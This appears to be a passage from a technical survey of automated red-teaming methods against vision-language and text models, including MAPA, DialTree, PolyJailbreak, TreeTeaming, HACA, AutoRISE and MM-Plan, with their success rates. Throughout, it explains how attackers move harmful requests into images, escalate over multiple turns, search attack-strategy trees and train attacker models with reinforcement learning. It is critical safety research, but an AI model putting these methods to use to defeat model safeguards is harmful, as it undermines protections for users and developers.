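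The MAPA attack tries three versions of each turn: text alone, the same text with a picture, and a version that moves the harmful terms from the text into the picture. It keeps the reply closest in meaning to the attack's goal, measured by comparing embeddings.

It then chooses its next step by comparing three similarity scores. *S*<sub>*i*</sub> is the similarity between the goal and the reply at the current turn, and *S*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the same for the previous turn. *S*′<sub>*i*</sub> is the similarity when the program sends the current prompt without the earlier conversation.

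| Condition | Next step |
|---|---|
| *S*<sub>*i*</sub> is higher than both *S*<sub>*i*−1</sub> and *S*′<sub>*i*</sub> | Advance to the next turn |
| *S*<sub>*i*</sub> is lower than *S*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, but *S*′<sub>*i*</sub> is higher than *S*<sub>*i*−1</sub> | Go back and redo the previous turn |
| Anything else | Regenerate the current turn |

If a prompt works better without the conversation, this suggests that the previous turn weakened the attack. A conversation can have up to five turns, with ten rounds of revision. If the conversation fails, the attacker reads what went wrong and writes a new plan, making at most three attempts.

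MAPA succeeded on an average of 97% of HarmBench goals against the three open models and on 88% against GPT-4o mini. The classifier that scored these results also determined when each attack stopped, so any harmless answer it misclassified as harmful ended the attack and counted as a success.

In tests on 30 goals, the full method succeeded 89% of the time on average, compared with 77% without the rules for advancing and stepping back. A text-only version reached 82%, so the pictures added about 7 points, or six more successes across the 90 combinations of goal and model.

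### DialTree trains on pruned trees

*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) introduces DialTree, an attacker that uses a tree during training but not during attacks. DialTree writes only text, but its training method could also apply to images.

The attacker is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It first learns the format from 397 example conversations, then trains against a much smaller Llama model. For each goal, it writes four versions of the first turn, then four continuations of each conversation, for up to five turns. After each turn, the program deletes conversations that have the wrong format or have gone off topic. If more than 32 remain, it keeps a random selection, whereas TAP keeps those with the highest scores.

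Every surviving conversation gets a reward of 1 if a classifier finds a harmful answer in it and 0 otherwise. GRPO then makes the attacker more likely to write conversations like the successful ones. Most conversations failed early in training, and penalizing everything in them also taught the attacker to abandon the required format. Within about 40 steps, nearly all its conversations were malformed. Guo and colleagues solved this by excluding the format markers in failed conversations from the update.

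On 200 HarmBench goals, with one conversation of up to five turns per goal, the trained attacker had an average success rate of 81.5% across 12 targets, including GPT-4o (86%) and Claude 4 Sonnet (71%). Before reinforcement learning, it averaged 37%. GPT-4o judged the answers, so the attacker could not have improved simply by learning to fool its training classifier.

The tree itself contributed a smaller part of the gain. In a reduced setting with two branches per turn, DialTree averaged a 77% success rate across ten targets, compared with 69% for ordinary GRPO, which trained on separate conversations. Random variation between training runs could account for some of this difference, since the standard deviation for individual closed models ranged from 3 to 11 points when the researchers repeated DialTree's training five times. Pruning mattered more. Without the format and topic checks, the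 success rate fell by an average of 25 points across three targets.

### Tree search against independent retries

Suppose an attack goes well for four turns and fails on the fifth. To test ten versions of the fifth turn, a tree search needs 14 calls to the target, four for the shared opening and one for each version. Ten separate conversations need 50. This is the main advantage of tree search over independent retries, and it depends on an interface that lets the attacker return to an earlier point in the conversation. If the opening caused the failure, starting a new conversation is a better use of the calls.

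Huang and colleagues compared tree search with linear search, which follows a single conversation, on 60 goals with GPT-4o as the target. Tree search reached the top score on 46 goals and linear search on 28. Linear search finished with the lowest possible score on 21 goals, and tree search on none. But the researchers don't say how many queries each method used, and a tree search can easily use several times as many. If every linear run had an independent 47% chance of success, two runs per goal would reach 72% and three would reach 85%, compared with 77% for tree search. Real retries would do somewhat worse, because a goal that fails once is more likely to fail again.

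Choi and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, although MAPA isn't a tree search. They let the older methods repeat their attacks until they had used roughly as many queries as MAPA. This raised Chain of Attack's average from 71% to 85% and cut MAPA's lead from 26 points to 12. On Llama 3.2 Vision, where each method used about 34 queries per goal, the lead was 7 points. Learning from failed attempts added little to plain repetition. In tests on 30 goals, MAPA averaged 80% with one attempt, 84% with three independent attempts, and 89% when it used the earlier failures to make each new plan.

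Guo and colleagues found that retries still helped a well-trained attacker. On four targets, DialTree's success rate rose from 85% with one conversation per goal to 99% with three. X-Teaming, an untrained system of several cooperating agents, went from 45% with one attempt to 79% with five. DialTree did better with one conversation than X-Teaming did with five attempts, but this comparison leaves out the queries DialTree made to the small model during training.

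None of these papers compares tree search with fresh starts using the same attacker and the same number of calls. Earlier tests of TAP on text models are also inconclusive, since TAP beat fresh starts in one study and lost to repeated sampling in another.

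## Search over attack strategies, 2025 to 2026

Tree search and fresh starts can both find an attack that works, but neither shows how many separate weaknesses the target has. An attack success rate of 90% could come from variations of one trick, which a single fix might stop, or from ten unrelated tricks that each need their own fix.

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning often settle on a few tricks, as Perez and colleagues found in 2022. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort text attacks into 35 known strategies. It then calculated the entropy of the result,

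$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of attacks that use strategy *k*. The number 2<sup>*H*</sup> is the effective number of strategies. Four strategies in equal use give exactly 4, while a 90–10 split between two gives about 1.4. An attacker that trained alone ended up with 1.9 effective strategies. One that trained together with a defender had 4.6.

Training against a defender that keeps learning doesn't always keep attacks diverse. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a small defender that learned from the successful attacks. Tava measured diversity as the average distance between embeddings of attacks on the same goal. After 24 updates, this distance was only 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's across three separate training runs, while success on the first attempt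 had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, the distance first rose well above its starting level, so an early check would have missed the later decline.

In 2025, programs for image-and-text attacks began searching for attack strategies, as AutoDAN-Turbo had done for text attacks. Some choose from a library of strategies that people compiled, and others have a language model invent new ones.

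### Choosing from a library

ARMs (2025) is an agent that chooses and combines existing attacks on vision-language models. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* that it connects to these attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside tools. They object that such agents work with whole attack methods instead of smaller parts that a program could recombine.

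Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PolyJailbreak*, had already divided attacks into smaller reusable operations. They first measured how much model safety differs between text and images, using 400 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one.

Wang and colleagues first used text requests alone to compare the language model Vicuna with LLaVA-1.5, which is Vicuna after further training to handle images. LLaVA gave harmful answers to 45.0% of the requests and Vicuna to 36.5%. They conclude that learning to handle images weakened Vicuna's refusals. But in another test in the same study, LLaVA's rate for plain text requests was 37%, 8 points lower than in the first, so the 8.5-point gap between the two models is weak evidence for that conclusion.

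Adding images raised LLaVA's attack success rate from 37% to between 63% and 77%, depending on the image, and even a blank image raised it to 64.5%. Images lowered Llama 3.2 Vision's rate from 24% to between 3.5% and 15%, yet the paper reports that they made both models more vulnerable. Its combined figure for each model pools the text-only version of a request with all the image versions, and apparently counts a success if any version worked. This pooling accounts for the entire increase reported for Llama 3.2 Vision.

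Wang and colleagues also measured how clearly the models' internal vectors separate harmful from harmless requests. They divided the distance between the centres of the two groups by the average distance within the groups, so a higher ratio means clearer separation. In a late layer, a blank image lowered the ratio from 0.45 to 0.34 in LLaVA and from 1.88 to 0.93 in Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama's ratio fell by about half, yet the model still gave fewer harmful answers, so the ratio is a poor predictor of a model's behaviour. These results are far too limited to support the claim that this asymmetry holds universally.

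PolyJailbreak first builds a profile of the target from public information and the target's answers about its policies. It then tries up to 15 times per goal, each time picking one change to the text, one change to the image, and one style of persuasion.

PolyJailbreak uses soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method, to learn which operations to pick. One network, the actor, chooses the operations and whether to refine the current text, vary it or start again. Two other networks, the critics, estimate how much reward each choice will eventually bring, and training uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating that reward. Training also rewards the actor for keeping its choices unpredictable, so that it doesn't settle on a few of them too early. After two failures in a row, the program forces a new start.

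Most of the reward depends on success and harmfulness, but part depends on stylistic variety. The program measures variety by the mix of characters, the range of vocabulary and how much the image differs from the last one, so an attacker can earn that part of the reward by rewording the same trick.

PolyJailbreak succeeded on an average of 83.3% of goals across eight models, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier attack, which used only text. Its success rate was 97.5% on GPT-4o but 34.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where a different text-only attack reached 46%. Combining rewritten text with new images worked better than using either alone. The rewritten text alone averaged 58.6%, and the new images with the original text averaged 21.1%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, each part alone succeeded about 25% of the time, and the two together succeeded 97% of the time.

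The learned choice of operations helped less consistently. After five attempts, PolyJailbreak led random choice and an evolutionary search by roughly 11 to 19 points on two difficult targets, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both simpler methods did well and credit the library, which means much of the attack's strength came from the people who compiled the library.

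Each of the eight target models failed against at least 84 different combinations of operations, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence of many separate ways to get past the models' defences. But the combinations overlap, and many could depend on one of the two text operations that did best on every model.

### How TreeTeaming builds its tree

*TreeTeaming* (March 2026) starts from a single example strategy, generates the rest, and organizes them in a tree. The root is the aim of getting unsafe content, the parent nodes are broad categories of attack, and each leaf is one strategy described in enough detail to carry out. A leaf can be used to produce an attack for any goal, unlike the nodes of TAP's tree, which are individual prompts.

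A language model called the orchestrator manages the tree. It begins by writing one to three categories with a total of three to six strategies. The program tries each strategy on 50 random questions from the test set and records its success rate. In every later round, the orchestrator either refines an existing strategy (exploitation) or adds a new one (exploration). To add one, it reads the whole tree, writes a strategy that differs from those already there, and files it under an existing category or a new one.

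A threshold decides between the two. A strategy qualifies for refinement only if its success rate is above

$$\tau = \max\left\{0.4\left(1 - \frac{N}{15}\right),\; 0.1\right\}$$

where *N* is the number of strategies so far and 15 is the maximum. After 6 strategies, the threshold is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. After 12, the first term is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the minimum of 0.1 applies. The orchestrator goes down the list from the highest success rate and refines the first strategy that is above the threshold and has had fewer than two refinements. If no strategy qualifies, it adds a new one.

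Suppose the tree has six strategies, and the best three succeed on 40%, 26% and 15% of questions. The orchestrator has already refined the first one twice, so it moves on to the second, which is just above the 24% needed to qualify. After refining the second twice as well, it adds a new strategy, because the third is still too weak. The search becomes less selective as the tree grows, and by the time there are 12 strategies, 15% is enough to qualify.

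The orchestrator only writes descriptions. A second component, the actuator, turns a description and a harmful question into an image and text. The actuator is a language model with 11 image tools, which can generate, edit, rotate, distort, recolour or join pictures. It plans a sequence of tool calls and carries them out one by one. Before each call, the program checks that the tool has the inputs it needs, such as two pictures to join.

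A small vision-language model, the consistency checker, then tests whether the finished attack follows the strategy. Without this test, a strategy's results could include successes and failures from attacks that didn't use it.

The search uses failed attacks in two feedback loops. In the first, a language model reads the target's reply and identifies why the attack failed, such as a refusal or an answer that wasn't harmful enough. The actuator uses this to revise the attack, up to five times. In the second, after all the attempts, the model identifies the most common reason for failure and stores it with the strategy. The orchestrator reads it before writing a refined version of the strategy.

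### TreeTeaming's results

*TreeTeaming* tested 12 models on the 500 SafeBench questions and reports an average attack success rate of 89.48%. The rate was 100% on LLaVA-1.5, 87.6% on GPT-4o, 76.4% on Qwen3-VL-235B and 61.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TreeTeaming had the highest rate of the methods compared on every model except GPT-4o, where MML's was higher. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it led MML by only 1.2 points.

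The study tested only two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both were old by the time the paper appeared. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 the month before. The results therefore provide little evidence about the leading products of 2026.

The comparison with Trust-VLM, an earlier program that refines attacks within one fixed strategy, is also uneven. Trust-VLM's own paper reports 82.0% on GPT-4o after up to 50 rounds of refinement. TreeTeaming allows up to five rounds per strategy, but tries up to 15 strategies on every question.

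Requests for legal, financial and health advice accounted for most of FigStep's successes on GPT-4o, but not most of TreeTeaming's. TreeTeaming succeeded on 80% of those requests and 91% of the rest. Three people also checked 200 answers, and their majority verdict matched that of the automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, on 91% of them.

To test whether the tree was useful, the researchers replaced it with a flat list. The orchestrator still had access to every existing strategy, but no categories to guide it.

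| Attack success rate (%) | Tree | Flat list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.0 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6 | 71.8 |

The difference was largest on the most difficult target. The researchers explain that new strategies in a flat list tend to be small variations on old ones, while categories lead to more varied ones. That is plausible, but the paper gives only one result for each search and doesn't estimate how much results would vary between searches of the same kind.

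Changing the starting threshold made little difference. On Gemma 3, starting at 0.8 instead of 0.4 lowered the success rate from 92.0% to 89.6%. On a small Qwen3-VL model, starting at 0.6 raised it from 78.0% to 79.2%.

The choice of model seems to matter more for the actuator than for the orchestrator. With Qwen3-VL-235B as the target, switching to the same stronger model raised the success rate by 8.8 points in the actuator and 4.2 points in the orchestrator.

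A transfer test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers sent GPT-4o finished attacks built against DeepSeek-VL, an open model that was much easier to attack, only 18.8% worked. When they reused only the strategies from the DeepSeek-VL tree and let the actuator write and revise new attacks for GPT-4o, the success rate was 81.6%. That was only 6 percentage points below the full search on GPT-4o, so choosing strategies specifically for GPT-4o added little. Most of the adaptation happened while the actuator was revising individual attacks. Reusing a tree also cut the time for each model from 11.75 hours to 6.82 hours.

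The success rate on GPT-4o was 87.6% with the consistency checker and 78.8% without it, but this gain may come only from how attacks were counted. Attacks that the checker would have rejected succeeded only 14.6% of the time, so rejecting about 12% of all attacks and leaving them out of the count would produce the entire gain. It isn't clear whether the program left rejected attacks out or replaced them. In a human check of 200 attacks, the checker wrongly rejected only 3 of the 173 that followed their strategy, but it also rejected only 12 of the 27 that didn't.

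### HACA: one strategy from every class

HACA, an attack that Zhao and colleagues introduced in August 2026, returns to a fixed library of strategies but requires each attack to combine different kinds. Its 30 strategies come from earlier papers and are divided into three classes for text and three for images, according to whether they change how the content is organised, what it seems to mean, or how it is encoded. For each goal, a language model picks one strategy from each of the six classes, trying to choose ones that support each other. HACA then generates the text and the image, and can query the target up to ten times.

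HACA's average success rate across five models was 95.48% on 350 SafeBench questions, which exclude the three advice topics. Its rate was 97.7% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.1% on VLGuard, a version of LLaVA with extra safety training. IDEATOR reached 64.6% on GPT-5 with the same limit of ten queries. Zhao and colleagues list TreeTeaming among the methods they compared but give no results for it. TreeTeaming's average of 89.48% was measured on different models with a different judge, so comparing it with HACA's average doesn't show which method is stronger.

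The component tests, on 50 questions about illegal activities with GPT-5 as the target, make the careful planning look less important.

| Version of HACA | Success rate (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 1.90 |
| Random choice of strategies | 94 | 3.24 |
| Text strategies only | 94 | 2.42 |
| Image strategies only | 24 | 8.70 |

The version that chose at random and the text-only version each failed on only three of the 50 questions. Planning mainly reduced the number of queries, and images added very little on this topic. The image-only version did badly partly because it kept the original harmful request in the text, where GPT-5 could easily recognise it.

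HACA also narrowed its own choice of strategies. Across 947 attacks on GPT-5, it never used 6 of its 30 strategies and used another 6 fewer than ten times each. Among text encodings, it chose the same strategy in 73% of attacks, and the entropy formula gives 1.8 effective strategies out of five. Attacks can therefore be similar even though each one covers all six classes. Because each attack combines six strategies, a developer also can't easily tell which of them the target failed to resist.

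Some of the successes may also be of little use to an attacker. The paper prints an example answer from GPT-5, much of which is ordinary advice about running a building, including air filtration, laundry and measures of occupant satisfaction.

### AutoRISE: searching over the attack program

TreeTeaming can change its strategies but not its procedure. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent rewrites the program that produces the attacks. AutoRISE works only with text, but the idea doesn't depend on the type of input.

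The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, can edit a single Python file. A separate program, which the agent can't change, runs the file for five minutes and scores the result. The agent reads which techniques worked on which targets, suggests a reason, and makes an edit to test it. If the score goes up, the edit stays, and otherwise the program undoes it. The agent also keeps notes from one cycle to the next. The score is

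$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,(d + n + c + t)$$

where *r* is the share of attempts that succeed. The other terms reward variety. The average embedding distance between prompts is *d*, and *n* is the share of prompts unlike those of the last three cycles. The last two are the share of harm categories with at least three successes (*c*) and the share of targets with at least one (*t*). An attempt succeeds if at least two of three judge models from different companies agree.

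Gautam and colleagues ran three versions on GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. In the first, the agent could adjust only numerical settings, such as how often to use each technique. In the second, it could also add written strategies to a library. In the third, it could change any part of the file. Average success rates over the last 13 cycles were 46%, 64% and 79%.

The comparison supports the idea that code access helps, but it covers only one target and one run of each version. The best cycles of the library and full-code versions were almost equal, at 83% and 85%, so code access seems to have made good results more consistent without raising the maximum much.

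The researchers then ran the full version against two groups of targets and kept the 200 best prompts from each run. Prompts from the run on four easier targets succeeded 40% of the time on five models that neither run had used, compared with 23% for the best existing collection. Prompts from the run on harder targets succeeded in 12.2% of attempts against GPT-5.4 and 26.8% against o4-mini, both of which were among its targets, and in 8.5% of attempts against GPT-5.2, which was not. The two runs cost $116 in total.

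Although the score rewarded variety, a few techniques produced most of the successes in both runs. In the easier run, three techniques that people had supplied at the start produced 90% of the successes. In the harder run, two techniques that the agent had added, one for each target, produced 97%. These results are useful to a developer who wants to know the worst current weakness, but they give little idea of which weaknesses would remain after it was fixed.

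### Distinct weaknesses or different wording

The variety terms failed to prevent this partly because embedding distance is a poor measure of how much strategies differ. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of prompts that shared a goal, a strategy or both. The average similarities below are for one of their embedding models and one set of strategies.

| What the two prompts share | Average similarity |
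|---|---|
| Same goal, same strategy | 0.717 |
| Same goal, different strategy | 0.649 |
| Different goal, same strategy | 0.347 |

Changing the goal lowered the similarity by 0.37, while changing the strategy lowered it by only 0.07. The pattern held with a second embedding model and another set of strategies. A program can therefore get a high diversity score by using one strategy on many topics. AutoRISE's distance term has this flaw because it compares prompts from eight categories of harm.

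Song and colleagues remove information about the goal from the embeddings before measuring distance, so that a change of topic doesn't count as diversity. On AdvBench, a text attacker called ADV-LLM had an uncorrected diversity score of 0.305, compared with 0.372 for their own attacker, CoFiBreak. After the correction, CoFiBreak scored 0.363 and ADV-LLM scored 0.004, because ADV-LLM had been writing nearly the same prompt every time and changing only the topic.

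Tava avoided the problem by comparing only attacks on the same goal. Even then, most of the distance between prompts comes from wording. In the table, two prompts with the same goal and strategy are 0.283 apart (1 minus their similarity), and a different strategy adds only 0.068. The narrowing Tava measured could therefore mean that the attacker stopped using some strategies, or that it kept them all and phrased them more uniformly.

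*TreeTeaming* claims that its strategies are more diverse than the published attacks combined, based on a small difference in text embeddings of each strategy's name and a prompt. The 15 strategies it found against GPT-4o had an average distance of 0.275, compared with 0.263 for 15 published attacks. With five strategies from each set, the published attacks were slightly further apart. The measure also leaves out the images, as the researchers acknowledge, and how similar two descriptions are may not match how similar the resulting pictures are.

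Counting labelled strategies comes closer to what a developer needs. Song and colleagues had a model label each successful attack using a list of 397 detailed techniques. Because more successes usually produce more labels, they compared attackers at the same number of successes. CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2 times as many techniques as the strongest baseline on three recent models. The most common techniques also differed between GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker that uses few techniques could make one of them look safer than it is.

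Varied attacks are useful only if they work. When Song and colleagues extended the diversity reward to ineffective attacks, diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but success on the first attempt dropped from 67% to 41%.

Labels still describe the attack rather than the fault in the target, so two techniques with different names may succeed for the same reason. In a side experiment, *TreeTeaming* took one simple pattern that kept appearing in its trees and added it to FigStep's pictures. FigStep's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 3.4% to 87.5%, almost exactly the rate that TreeTeaming achieved with its full set of strategies. The same change raised the MM-SafetyBench attack's rate from 4.9% to 86.0%. These results suggest that exploiting a single weakness in GPT-4o would have been enough to roughly match the full search's success rate, though the search may have found many separate weaknesses.

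A more direct test would be to train the target to resist one strategy and then retry the others. Any that stop working probably relied on the same weakness as the first, while the rest exploit weaknesses the developer still has to fix.

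## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, 2026

TreeTeaming and HACA leave the attacker's weights unchanged and store what works as written strategies. Red-TTT trains some weights but resets them after each goal. An attacker can also train on many goals and keep the updated weights, so that the training helps with goals it has never seen. Perez and colleagues trained a model to write questions by reinforcement learning in 2022, and Guo and colleagues trained an attacker for whole conversations in 2025, but both worked only with text.

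*Jailbreak-R1* (2025), which describes another text attacker, gives the aim of such training. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g)}\big[R(g,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *g* is a goal from the collection *D*, *a* is an attack that the attacker π<sub>θ</sub> writes for *g*, and *R* is the reward after the target answers. The last term measures how far the attacker has moved from π<sub>ref</sub>, the model it started as, and β sets the size of the penalty.

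The variety of training goals seems to affect the attacks a model learns. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that early experiments with a single goal, rewarded by an automatic detector, produced simpler attacks and more attempts that fooled the detector. These problems were rare with many goals and judge models. Training made the 8-billion-parameter attacker more effective, but its successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. An extra reward for variety sometimes helped and sometimes made training collapse.

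*Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025) describes an early attacker for vision-language models, trained alongside a defender. OpenAI's attacker *GPT-Red* has had less training on images and content-policy jailbreaks than on other attacks. Two systems from 2026, MM-Plan and MAMJ, both use GRPO and show in more detail what training adds to image-and-text attacks.

### How GRPO scores a group

A reward of 0.4 may be excellent on a goal that the target nearly always refuses and poor on an easy one, so the training program has to compare each reward with a baseline. PPO, an older method, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model DeepSeekMath, has no critic and instead compares each attempt with other attempts at the same prompt. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a critic is typically as large as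 the model in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that leaving it out saves memory, but that GRPO usually needs more attempts per prompt because it has only those attempts to compare.

The attacker makes *n* attempts at the same goal and receives the rewards *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*n*</sub>. The advantage of attempt *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

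Suppose the judge gives four attacks scores of 1, 2, 2 and 5, and the program converts them to rewards between 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.375.

| Attempt | Judge's score | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.375 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.625 | 1.67 |

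The update makes the fourth attack more likely and the other three less likely, because those three fell below the group's average. This includes the second and third attacks, even though they did better than the first.

GRPO also limits how much the attacker can change in one update. Let ρ be the new attacker's probability of producing an attack divided by the old attacker's. The program multiplies the advantage by ρ, but with a limit of 20%, raising ρ above 1.2 earns no further credit. If ρ rose to 1.5 for the fourth attack, the credit would be 1.2 × 1.67 = 2.0 instead of 2.5. The penalty for moving away from the original model applies in addition to this limit.

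If all four attacks get the same reward, whether they all failed or all succeeded, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *DAPO* (2025) drops these groups and keeps sampling until rewards vary within every group in the batch. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed in a mathematics experiment that the pull towards the original model dominates the update when rewards are equal.

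Equal rewards are common when the judge reports only success or failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the chance of an uninformative group as

$$P = p^{\,n} + (1-p)^{n}$$

With four attempts per goal and a 10% success rate, all four attempts fail for 66% of goals. With a 1% success rate, the share is 96%, so the attacker learns almost nothing against the targets that are hardest to attack. The share is higher still if some goals are much harder than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a reward with more levels as a remedy. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) mentions two other remedies from prompt injection research: combining the rewards from several targets and comparing attacks with each other.

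With a graded reward, a meaningless difference in the judge's scores can affect the attacker's training as much as a real success. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* adds 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing, which lowers the largest advantage in the first group from 1.73 to 0.07.

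### Harm that depends on the image

In FigStep and many other visible attacks, the picture contains a request that could have been written as text. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, from researchers at Tulane University and Amazon, defines a different kind of attack. For example, a user might upload a technical drawing of a prohibited device and ask how the parts fit together. The question is harmless by itself and the drawing contains no hidden instruction, but a correct answer would be harmful.

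An image, a question and a harmful goal have what the researchers call Visual Exclusivity if they meet three conditions.

1. *Text insufficiency.* A text-only model that receives the question without the image almost never fulfils the goal, even when the question is reworded.
2. *Visual sufficiency.* A capable vision-language model that receives the image can fulfil the goal, in one turn or over several.
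3. *Non-textual irreducibility.* The text-only model still almost never fulfils the goal when it also receives a description of the image, or the words in it, up to 512 tokens long.

FigStep fails the third condition because software that reads text in images would recover the whole request. A labelled diagram can still meet the condition if the answer depends on how the parts connect, not only on their names.

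The researchers collected 440 examples for a benchmark called VE-Safety. The images come from the open internet and include circuit diagrams, floor plans, chemical formulas and medical pictures. The goals fall into 15 categories based on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, with 164 examples under illegal activity. Many questions appear with several images, so that an attacker can't succeed by memorising one.

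To check the first condition, the researchers sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 the 440 questions without images, and none succeeded. Adding captions written by the same model didn't help. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 refuses many harmful requests, so these failures don't prove that the text lacked the necessary information. A model without refusal training would have been a clearer test. The captions were also limited to 512 tokens, and a longer one might capture a simple floor plan. Human review provides better support. Three people reviewed 100 random examples and all agreed that the goal required the image in 96 of them.

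### How MM-Plan plans a conversation

MM-Plan, the attacker in the same paper, plans the whole conversation before it sends the first message. The planner is Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open vision-language model, so it can examine the image. The plan gives a role, a background story, the number of turns (up to ten), and a message for each turn. Each message comes with an instruction to crop the image, cover or blur part of it, or leave it unchanged. A program then carries out the plan.

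One of the two reasons the researchers give for planning in advance is that the opening turns of an attack often produce nothing harmful. An attacker trained on each turn's immediate result may therefore never learn to use them, even if they help later. A reward for the whole conversation credits those turns when the attack later succeeds.

The second reason for planning in advance is that it needs fewer exchanges with the target than exploring every path. If an attacker considers eight options at each of five turns, the full tree has 8<sup>5</sup> = 32,768 paths. Eight complete plans of five turns need only 8 × 5 = 40 exchanges, but they cover only eight paths. An attacker that wrote each message in response to the target's last answer could also practise on eight separate conversations in 40 exchanges. The paper reports no test against such an attacker trained with GRPO, so it doesn't establish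 that planning in advance works better.

A plan written in advance also can't be adjusted to the target's replies. In some failed attacks, the target answered cooperatively but turned the conversation towards protective advice. In others, the small planner misidentified something in the image and the target corrected it. An attacker that read these replies could have changed its next prompts.

The reward for a plan is

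$$R = V\,(r_{\text{succ}} + r_{\text{prog}} - 0.1\, r_{\text{turn}} - 0.5\, r_{\text{goal}})$$

*V* is 1 if the program can read the plan and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how far the conversation fulfilled the goal (*r*<sub>succ</sub>) and how much each turn contributed on average (*r*<sub>prog</sub>), and both ratings are rescaled to between 0 and 1. *r*<sub>turn</sub> is the share of the ten turns used, and *r*<sub>goal</sub> is 1 if the conversation lost its connection with the goal.

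For example, a five-turn plan with a success rating of 0.6 and a progress rating of 0.5 earns 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 1.05. A pleasant five-turn conversation that never approaches the goal might get a progress rating of 0.4 and no success rating. Without the last penalty, it would earn 0.35, which could be the highest reward in a group of failed conversations. The penalty lowers its reward to −0.15.

For each of 80 training examples, the planner writes four plans, and GRPO compares their rewards. Training goes through the examples ten times, producing 3,200 plans. At about one cent per plan, training against GPT-5 cost around $30, not counting the eight graphics processors that ran the planner. The researchers released the benchmark but withheld the trained weights.

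### MM-Plan's results

The researchers tested MM-Plan on 320 examples it had not trained on. The table also shows the same planner before training and, for each target, the most successful of four earlier attacks. One of those four attacks, Crescendo, gradually escalates a text conversation.

| Attack success rate (%) | Untrained planner | Best earlier attack | MM-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 18.1 | 25.6 (SI-Attack) | 64.4 |
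| InternVL3-8B | 34.7 | 45.0 (Crescendo) | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.5 | 33.8 (Crescendo) | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9.4 | 14.4 (Crescendo) | 36.9 |
| GPT-5 | 0.9 | 3.1 (Crescendo) | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.1 | 15.0 (Crescendo) | 27.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.7 | 24.4 (FigStep) | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9 | 15.9 (Crescendo) | 43.8 |

MM-Plan had the highest success rate on every target. According to the abstract, its rate was two to five times that of earlier attacks, but the range in the table is 1.4 to 4.5 times. The earlier attacks were also at a disadvantage, because Crescendo had to use the untrained 4-billion-parameter model as its attacker and none of them had been trained against the target.

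The comparison with the untrained planner is cleaner and shows that training had a large effect. When the untrained planner wrote 16 plans per example and the program used the highest-scoring one, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 9.7% to 15.9%, still well below the 46.3% that MM-Plan reached with one plan. MM-Plan's training used 3,200 plans, or ten for each of the 320 test examples, so training seems to have been a better use of plans than choosing the best of 16. Three separate training runs gave rates between 45.6% and 47.2%.

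The reward made much of the difference, as the researchers found by adding its parts one at a time.

| Attack success rate (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.5 | 9.7 |
| Success or failure only | 30.6 | 10.3 |
| Graded success | 38.8 | 25.3 |
| Graded success and goal penalty | 42.5 | 30.6 |
| Graded success and progress | 47.5 | 35.6 |
| All parts | 54.4 | 46.3 |

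Training the attacker on success or failure alone barely raised its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the starting rate of 9.7%, about two-thirds or more of the groups of four attempts would contain no success. The same reward raised the rate by 8 percentage points on Qwen3-VL-8B, where successes were more common.

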